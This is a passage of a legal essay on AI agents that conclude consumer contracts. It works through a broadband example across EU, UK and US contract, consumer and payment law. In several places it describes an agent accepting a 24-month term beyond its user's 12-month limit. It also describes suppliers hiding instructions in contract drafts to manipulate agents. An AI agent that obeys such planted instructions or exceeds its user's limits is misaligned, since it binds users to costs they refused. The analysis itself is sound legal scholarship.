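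The user also can't insist on a 12-month contract at €38 if the supplier offered that price only for 24 months. A user who rejects the 24-month deal loses that price too, unless the supplier agrees to a new contract.

If the user objects after three months and wins, they would normally still pay for the service they received, about €114 at the contract price. The supplier loses the other €798 it expected but no longer has to provide the line for the remaining 21 months.

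### If the supplier could not read it

Now suppose the 12-month limit was only in the user's instructions to the agent. The supplier saw an agent with access to the user's account and a valid signature, asking for a very common kind of contract.

The agent still had no actual authority, but the supplier now has a good case. The user set up the agent, gave it the means to sign and sent it to buy broadband. These acts by the user could lead a reasonable supplier to believe that the agent was free to settle the length of the contract, and the private limit doesn't change that. Under the tool theory, the user made a mistake that the supplier couldn't have noticed. Article 8 doesn't help the user, because its second condition isn't met.

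The contract would therefore probably bind the user for 24 months, unless consumer law lets them cancel it or removes the term. The result could be different for a more unusual contract, such as one for 15 years, because even a supplier that didn't know about the limit should have suspected an error.

The user could then try to recover the loss from the agent's provider. UNCITRAL's guide leaves such claims to national law. The extra 12 months cost €456, but the user gets broadband for that money. If they would have paid €35 a month elsewhere, the loss is only €36. A user who moves to an address the supplier doesn't serve could lose the full €456. The agent provider's terms may limit what it has to pay, and few people would sue over amounts this small.

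### When a limit counts as readable

Many real cases will lie between these two. General agency and contract principles suggest the following results:

| What the supplier had | Supplier's claim to 24 months |
|---|---|
| A 12-month limit in a field its system could read | Weak |
| A link to the mandate, which it did not open | Depends on whether suppliers normally open such links |
| A mandate with a field its system did not recognise | Uncertain |
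| An older mandate that allowed 24 months | Fairly strong, unless it should have checked for a newer one |
| Only the agent's statement that it could sign for 24 months | Weak without supporting conduct by the user |
| No sign that an agent was involved | Strong |

A supplier will find it hard to excuse missing a machine-readable limit. It can plausibly claim to have overlooked a limit halfway down a long email. But a program can compare 24 with 12 in two fields almost instantly, so a supplier that received the limit in a field and didn't check it looks careless. In Moffatt, the tribunal didn't expect a bereaved customer to compare two web pages. A company with an automated sales system has less reason to expect that leniency.

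Under section 15 of UETA, a system can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, so the supplier can't argue that the mandate never arrived just because no employee saw it. But receipt doesn't mean that the supplier understood the mandate. The section also requires the record to be in a form that the receiving system can process, so if the mandate is in an unusual file format, the supplier may not have legally received the user's limit.

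Payment protocols can create an expectation that suppliers check mandates. Under AP2, a merchant that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat the check as failed. A supplier that agreed to follow AP2 and accepted the contract anyway would have trouble arguing that its reliance was reasonable. If most suppliers check mandates, courts may also start to expect the others to do so, since UNCITRAL's guide includes trade practice among the relevant circumstances.

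An agent's apparent authority can continue after its actual authority ends, until the other side has notice. In the earlier example, the agent accepted a contract two minutes after the user revoked the mandate, before the supplier knew, so the contract probably binds the user. The user has a much better argument if the mandate included an instruction for the supplier to check the mandate's status before accepting, and that check would have shown the revocation.

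### A visible mandate that leaves out a limit

Showing the supplier a mandate can also hurt the user. AP2's standard constraints don't cover a contract's minimum term. If the user signs a mandate that limits the payment and the suppliers but not the contract's length, the supplier can present it as the user's own statement of the agent's powers and argue that it allowed a 24-month term. Without the mandate, the supplier would have to argue that from the circumstances.

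The case of the $50 camera that cost $80 raises the same problem. A merchant that knew only about the signed mandate could reasonably rely on the higher figure, so the user may have a better claim against whoever wrote the misleading approval screen.

A user can reduce this risk by adding a general entry, such as "the agent may not accept a minimum term unless this mandate permits it". The entry should have its own field so that the supplier's program can act on it.

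Users don't have to show the supplier every limit. Revealing a 12-month maximum barely weakens the user's bargaining position, but revealing a €40 maximum encourages the supplier to offer exactly €40. If only the wallet can read the price limit, however, the supplier gets no warning, and the user may still owe money for a payment that the wallet blocks. AP2 offers a compromise in which the supplier sees the limit after signing its offer but before the contract takes effect.

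## Checking the terms against consumer-protection law

A supplier may be unable to enforce a term even if the agent had authority to accept it and the contract binds the user. Many consumer rights are mandatory, so neither consumers nor their agents can sign them away. An agreement therefore has to comply with both the agent's mandate and the law.

The two tests are independent. EU telecoms law lets a broadband supplier ask for a minimum term of up to 24 months, so the 24-month contract breaks the user's mandate but not that law. Conversely, if the user had told the agent that arbitration was fine, the arbitration clause would be within the mandate, but a court might still refuse to enforce it.

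An unlawful term rarely cancels the whole contract. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term. A checking program should therefore compare the mandate with both the contract as written and the contract as changed by mandatory rules. The written version still matters because many people obey clauses that a court would strike out, so an agent should refuse a void clause rather than rely on a court to ignore it.

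### Rules that a program can apply

Some consumer rules need little more than a date or a number:

| Rule | What a program can check | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| EU: broadband minimum term of at most 24 months | The number of months | Very little |
| EU: exit from a renewed broadband contract with at most one month's notice | The notice period and any exit charge | Very little |
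| EU and UK: 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts | The deadline | Whether an exception applies |
| EU and UK: required information, such as the total price and how to cancel | Whether each field is filled in | Whether the information is clear |
| UK: an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer for claims of up to £5,000 | The size of the claim | Very little |

These rules can change the result of a containment check. As written, the broadband contract renews for 12 months, and a user who forgets to give notice owes €921 in total. But the European Electronic Communications Code, which member states put into national law, lets customers leave a renewed contract at any time with at most one month's notice. A user who gives notice on the first day of the renewal pays for at most one more month, for a total of at most €503. That is still over €480, so a user whose limit covers everything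 they could owe without making a new decision should have the agent ask for a contract without automatic renewal.

The right to withdraw is even more useful. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, describes it as a right to cancel within 14 days for any reason. If the agent accepts the contract on 1 February 2027, the user has until the end of 15 February to cancel. The right also covers the 24-month contract, even if the supplier could not have known about the 12-month limit.

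A user who asked for the service to start at once has to pay for the days they used. The 12-month offer has €420 in monthly charges and a €45 fee, so after ten days the user owes 465 × 10/365 = €12.74. If the contract prices installation separately and the supplier has finished it, the user owes the full fee, and €56.51 in total.

UK consumers generally have a right to cancel online purchases, but US federal law provides no general right to do so. A user who has this right must learn of the contract in time to use it, so the agent should forward the contract on the day it accepts.

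### Terms that need a judge

Whether other terms are valid depends on what a court considers fair. Under article 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties didn't individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment.

In Aziz (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply this test. To find an imbalance, a court compares the consumer's position under the term with their position under ordinary national rules. To assess good faith, it asks whether a supplier dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

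A program can flag suspicious clauses by comparing them with an annex to the directive that lists terms that may be unfair. These include clauses that stop consumers from going to court by requiring arbitration, and renewal clauses with an unreasonably early deadline for objecting. The list is only indicative, so a match doesn't prove that a clause is unfair. The broadband contract's arbitration clause clearly needs attention, but its 30-day deadline for giving notice doesn't look especially early.

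The Court of Justice dealt with a similar arbitration clause in Mostaza Claro (2006). A mobile phone company had taken a customer to arbitration because she left before her minimum term ended. She lost, then argued that the clause was invalid. The court held that Spanish judges had to annul the award if the clause was unfair, even though she hadn't raised the point during the arbitration.

US law is much less favourable to the user. The Federal Arbitration Act generally makes arbitration clauses enforceable, even in consumer contracts, unless an ordinary contract defence such as unconscionability applies. A verifier therefore has to determine which country's law governs the contract before it can test the clause.

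### Does bargaining between agents remove the protection?

The EU directive applies only to terms that the parties didn't individually negotiate. When lawmakers adopted it, consumers almost never negotiated a broadband contract. If agents bargain over every clause, suppliers could argue that the directive no longer applies.

The argument fails if the supplier's template already contained the arbitration clause and the agents discussed only price and fees. A term always counts as not negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence its substance. Negotiating one term doesn't remove the protection for the rest of the contract if it is still a standard contract. A supplier that claims the parties negotiated a standard term has to prove it.

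Now suppose that the user's agent accepts arbitration in return for €2 off the monthly price, and the agents rewrite the clause together. The supplier has three reasonable arguments:

- The clause was not drafted in advance, and the customer's side changed it.
- If the agent's acceptance counts as the user's act, its bargaining should count too. The user can't adopt only the half that helps.
- The directive protects people who know less and have less bargaining power than the supplier, and a capable agent may reduce both disadvantages. Twigg-Flesner, in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, asks whether the law should still assume that consumers are informationally disadvantaged.

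The user can answer that the directive refers to the consumer's influence, and this consumer didn't know that anyone was discussing arbitration. In Ibercaja Banco (2020), a borrower had written by hand that she understood a term limiting how far her interest rate could fall. The Court of Justice held that her statement alone didn't prove she had been able to influence the term. Attribution also serves a different purpose from the unfairness test, since it protects the supplier's reliance on the deal rather than protecting the consumer from the deal's content.

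Using a good agent doesn't make the user a business. In Costea (2015), the court held that even a lawyer can be a consumer, because the definition depends on the purpose of the contract, not on the person's knowledge. The ruling supports the user only indirectly, since a consumer can still negotiate a term.

The user's best argument may be that a language model can produce a standard form in new words every time. Suppose an auditor reruns the supplier's agent 1,000 times, with customers' agents that ask for different dispute clauses, and 990 contracts end up with compulsory arbitration on the same terms. The wording may differ in all of them, but the supplier in effect decided the substance in advance. The supplier bears the burden of proof, so it would need records showing that its agent would really have accepted other terms.

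The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on bargaining between agents. The most sensible test is whether the customer's side had a realistic chance to change the particular clause. On that test, a clause that stays the same in every negotiation is still open to review, but one that the agent actually accepted in exchange for a discount may not be. A verifier should treat the second kind as a legal risk for the user.

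The user's approval shows consent to the clause, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a user who can only accept or refuse a fixed clause can't influence its content.

National law can make the question less important because the directive only sets a minimum. French law, for example, also covers terms that the parties freely negotiated. Under the EU's 2013 directive on alternative dispute resolution, a consumer who agrees in advance to use an officially approved dispute body keeps the right to go to court, even if the clause was negotiated. That rule doesn't cover every private arbitrator.

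The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers all terms between a trader and a consumer, negotiated or not. Bargaining between the agents may affect whether a clause is fair, but it can't exempt the clause from review. For the broadband user, the £5,000 rule settles most cases anyway, since few disputes over a €465 contract would exceed that amount.

The UK Act exempts the main subject of the contract and the price from the fairness test if the relevant term is transparent and prominent. A term is prominent if an average consumer would be aware of it. Prominence is hard to judge when only an agent has seen the term.

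### Information that only the agent has seen

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a supplier must give the consumer certain information, including the total price and the right to withdraw, before the consumer enters an online contract. It is unclear whether sending this information to the consumer's AI agent is enough.

One argument for treating information given to an AI agent as given to its user is that the law normally treats people as knowing what their human agents learn while acting for them. The result may be the same if the software is only a tool, because it then resembles an email inbox, and a letter can legally count as received even if the recipient never opens it. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, also points out that long disclosures overwhelm people but not AI agents, which can pick out what matters to a particular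 user.

On the other hand, the duty to inform consumers exists so that a person can make an informed decision, and an agent might never pass the information on to its user. In Content Services (2012), under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that a link to a web page wasn't enough, because consumers had to fetch the information themselves. A supplier that shows its terms to an agent through a link that expires within minutes would have an even weaker case.

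If a supplier doesn't tell the consumer about the right to withdraw, the consumer gets 12 more months to do so, in this example until 15 February 2028 instead of 15 February 2027. The consumer may also owe nothing for the service already received. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to a man who withdrew after an electrician had finished work on his house, and he didn't have to pay. A broadband supplier that informed only the agent could in the worst case lose the full €465. It can avoid this risk cheaply by also emailing the user.

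The order button causes a similar problem. A consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button that states it. If the supplier doesn't ensure this, the order doesn't bind the consumer. An agent that browses like a person can click the button, but one that sends data directly to the supplier's system never encounters it. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can make this acknowledgement or the user has to confirm separately.

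A user who signs an open AP2 mandate accepts in advance that the agent may spend money. It is debatable whether this counts as an acknowledgement made "when placing the order", because the user doesn't yet know the supplier or the price. Until a court or legislator decides, the supplier's safest course is to ask the user to confirm the finished contract, although this removes much of the benefit of delegation.

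### Whose weakness counts when someone manipulates an agent?

Under EU law, whether a commercial practice is unfair generally depends on how it would affect an average consumer, or an average member of a vulnerable group that it targets. This test works badly for a hidden instruction in a supplier's draft. No human would see the instruction, so it can't mislead an average consumer in the usual way, but it may make the agent accept a 24-month term.

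Busch expects agents to resist some tricks that work on people, such as countdown timers and messages that shame the customer for declining, although the evidence is inconclusive. Agents also have weaknesses that people don't share. For example, someone can alter an image in a way that people can't see but that makes an agent misidentify it.

A court could judge the supplier's conduct by its effect on an average agent. But agents differ widely and improve within months, so the standard would keep changing. It would also be harsh on people who can only afford a weak model, who may get worse prices without noticing, as happened in Anthropic's market. A supplier that recognises a weak agent and raises the price might be exploiting a vulnerability, even if the user is a healthy adult with legal training.

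It seems better to judge manipulation by what the supplier tried to do and the decision that resulted. A supplier has no honest reason to hide a command in a contract, however easily the agent was fooled. An agent's mistake about clear and truthful terms would not count as manipulation.

The user's own circumstances still matter, because an agent may reveal that its user is short of money or must move within a week. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) recommends keeping the average-consumer standard but taking such temporary vulnerabilities into account.

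The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would reword the test for vulnerable consumers without mentioning their AI agents. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new wording covers disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The proposal would also ban online interfaces that deceive consumers or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. A hidden instruction arguably distorts the user's economic behaviour, since the user ends up with a contract they would have refused.

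### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, a non-profit that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on "digital assistants" on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules aren't law, but legislators can copy them. They distinguish the consumer's contract with the assistant's provider from the contract that the assistant helps to make with a business.

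As a starting point, the assistant's actions count as the consumer's. In return, the provider must design the assistant so that the consumer stays in control. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes several of the articles in the table below.

| Rule | What it could mean for the broadband user |
|---|---|
| The consumer can set parameters | The user enters a price limit and a maximum term |
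| Article 6: the assistant asks for confirmation or gives the consumer a chance to object, unless the consumer opts out | The user can stop the 24-month contract before it binds them |
| The consumer can suspend or disconnect the assistant | The user can stop the negotiation |
| Article 12: the provider must deal with conflicts of interest | The user learns that the provider earns a commission from the supplier |
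| Article 15: the provider must warn about problematic trading partners it becomes aware of | The user hears about a supplier that doesn't honour its contracts |
| Article 22: an action may not count as the consumer's if it departs from reasonable expectations | The 24-month contract may not bind the user |

An agent that needs the user's confirmation can't form a contract while the user is asleep. If the user only has a chance to object, the contract goes ahead unless they act in time, so their protection depends heavily on the notice and the length of the waiting period.

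At the same webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rules treat assistants as tools, since many of the rules resemble the law on human agents. Tang also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A supplier that had no way of seeing the 12-month limit could lose a contract through article 22 without doing anything wrong. Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, both warned that some duties on providers could discourage innovation.

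Someone has to bear the loss from an unpredictable agent, and the provider is often in the best position to reduce it. Unlike the household or the supplier, the provider can test the agent, fix a fault for all users at once and buy insurance. But if providers had to pay for every bad bargain, they might ask users to confirm everything, so provider liability would work best for clear breaches, such as exceeding a recorded parameter.

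### CERRE's proposal to put consumer rights into protocols

Busch was one of the four legal scholars who led the Institute's project, so his CERRE paper isn't an independent assessment of it. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper appeared in, although the views are his own.

The paper proposes "compliance by protocol". Agents that exchange data directly never see a withdrawal button, so a supplier could offer a withdrawal function that an agent can call. AP2 or a similar protocol could also have mandatory fields for the information the law requires and for how to bring a dispute. A broadband contract without a withdrawal deadline would then fail validation automatically.

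This would suit the rules in the first table above. But it can't replace a court's judgement on good faith. A supplier can also fill in every field correctly and still write an unfair clause. Busch also recommends waiting to write detailed rules until it is clearer which protocols will dominate. If legislators chose a protocol too early, they could give its owner an advantage and leave consumers with an outdated standard.

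For agents that act without confirmation, the paper favours stricter design rules and "circuit-breakers" that involve the user again for expensive purchases or certain types of product. A €500 threshold would miss the €465 broadband contract, and an agent could split a larger purchase to stay below the threshold. Long commitments and arbitration clauses would therefore need their own triggers.

### The Digital Fairness Act

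The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force, so they are unlikely to help a user who signs a broadband contract in early 2027.

Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. As Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains, a consumer who first uses such an agent would have to choose between

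- confirming every contract,
- confirming only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a price threshold, and
- letting the agent act without confirmation.

The consumer could change this choice at any time. An agent that asks for confirmation would have to show the key information first. According to the recitals, which explain the proposal, consumers keep their rights even if they let the agent act alone.

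An agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation every time, whatever the consumer chose. This rule targets a breach of loyalty that no containment check can detect. If the broadband supplier paid the agent's provider €30 for each new customer, the agent could not sign by itself, whereas an agent funded by subscriptions could.

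Article 27 would reduce the information duties when both sides use automated systems. Article 26 would not cover financial services. Breaching the new rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the proposal more generally for expecting people to protect themselves through settings and repeated choices. That criticism mainly concerns addictive design, but it also fits article 26, because a user who turns off confirmation on the first day to save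 time gives up the strongest safeguard before seeing what the agent does.

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but leave the Unfair Contract Terms Directive in place, so the argument about individual negotiation would probably continue.

### Guidance in the UK and the US

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a research paper on AI agents and consumers and a guide for businesses in March 2026, according to the law firm Bristows. Another law firm, Cripps, says the guidance applies existing consumer law in full. A business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built or hosts the agent.

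That clearly covers the broadband supplier's agent, so if the agent promises free installation, the supplier can't blame the software company. This also gives suppliers a reason to test an agent before buying it and to agree with its developer on who pays for mistakes. But the comparison with an employee doesn't settle what happens when the consumer's own agent makes a bad deal.

Congress wrote the main US rules before such agents existed, and there seems to be no federal guide comparable to the CMA's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including those of companies that provide agents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers may violate consumer protection or antitrust law if they favour their own goods or list only merchants that pay them.

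The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal statute, requires sellers of online subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms clearly, get the consumer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The broadband supplier would therefore face the same question as in Europe, whether an agent can give informed consent for its user.

### When a bank must refund an over-limit purchase

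A bank's duty to refund depends mainly on whether the user authorised the payment. This duty is separate from whether the contract is fair or binds the user.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. Under its official interpretation, a consumer who lets someone make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority they were given, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The rule refers to people, but if an AI agent is only a tool, the user made the payment themselves, so the result is probably the same.

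A credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is capped at $50, but a payment isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had apparent authority. In Martin v American Express (1978), a cardholder let a business associate charge up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that this was not unauthorised use, so the cap didn't apply. A court would probably treat the broadband user's private €40 limit the same way.

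Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. A spending limit that appears only in a chat with the agent therefore doesn't change what the bank agreed to check. If the bank accepted a signed payment mandate with a €40 maximum and let €77 through, the user has a strong argument that they did not consent to the payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

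| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded a limit the bank didn't know about | Authorised | Usually authorised | Authorised |
| The bank ignored a limit it had agreed to enforce | Unclear | Unclear | Probably unauthorised |
| A thief used stolen payment details | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A hidden instruction made the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

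The EU directive also allows refunds of some authorised payments. The user can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the supplier collected the money itself, the user didn't approve an exact amount, and the charge was higher than the user could reasonably expect. An unexplained monthly charge of €90 might qualify. A €41 charge that follows the agreed price schedule probably wouldn't, even though it breaks the mandate.

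In the US, a credit card holder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. That helps if the line never works, but not if the supplier delivers exactly what the agent agreed to.

### Claims against the agent's provider

If neither the supplier nor the bank has to pay, the user can try to recover the loss from the company that provides the agent. Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide such losses among the consumer, the provider and the trader.

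The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect. If a provider advertised that its agent keeps to users' limits, an agent that ignores a recorded 12-month limit doesn't meet this requirement. The user can ask the provider to fix the agent and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract with the provider. These remedies don't undo the broadband contract. A price reduction also doesn't help if the agent was free, and whether the user can claim damages depends on national law.

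The new EU Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses such as an overpriced contract.

Providers often try to exclude liability in their terms of service. In the EU and the UK, courts can review those exclusions for fairness, and the argument that a term was individually negotiated rarely arises because users accept the provider's standard terms as they are. In the US, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a clause making the user responsible for everything could be unconscionable. It also points out that companies can't use their terms to remove the user's limited right under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act to escape the effects of errors.

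To win damages, the user would still have to show that the agent was at fault and that this caused a loss. For the 24-month contract, the recorded limit and the accepted term prove the breach. Bad bargaining within the agent's limits is much harder to prove, because the user would have to show what a competent agent would have obtained from the same supplier.
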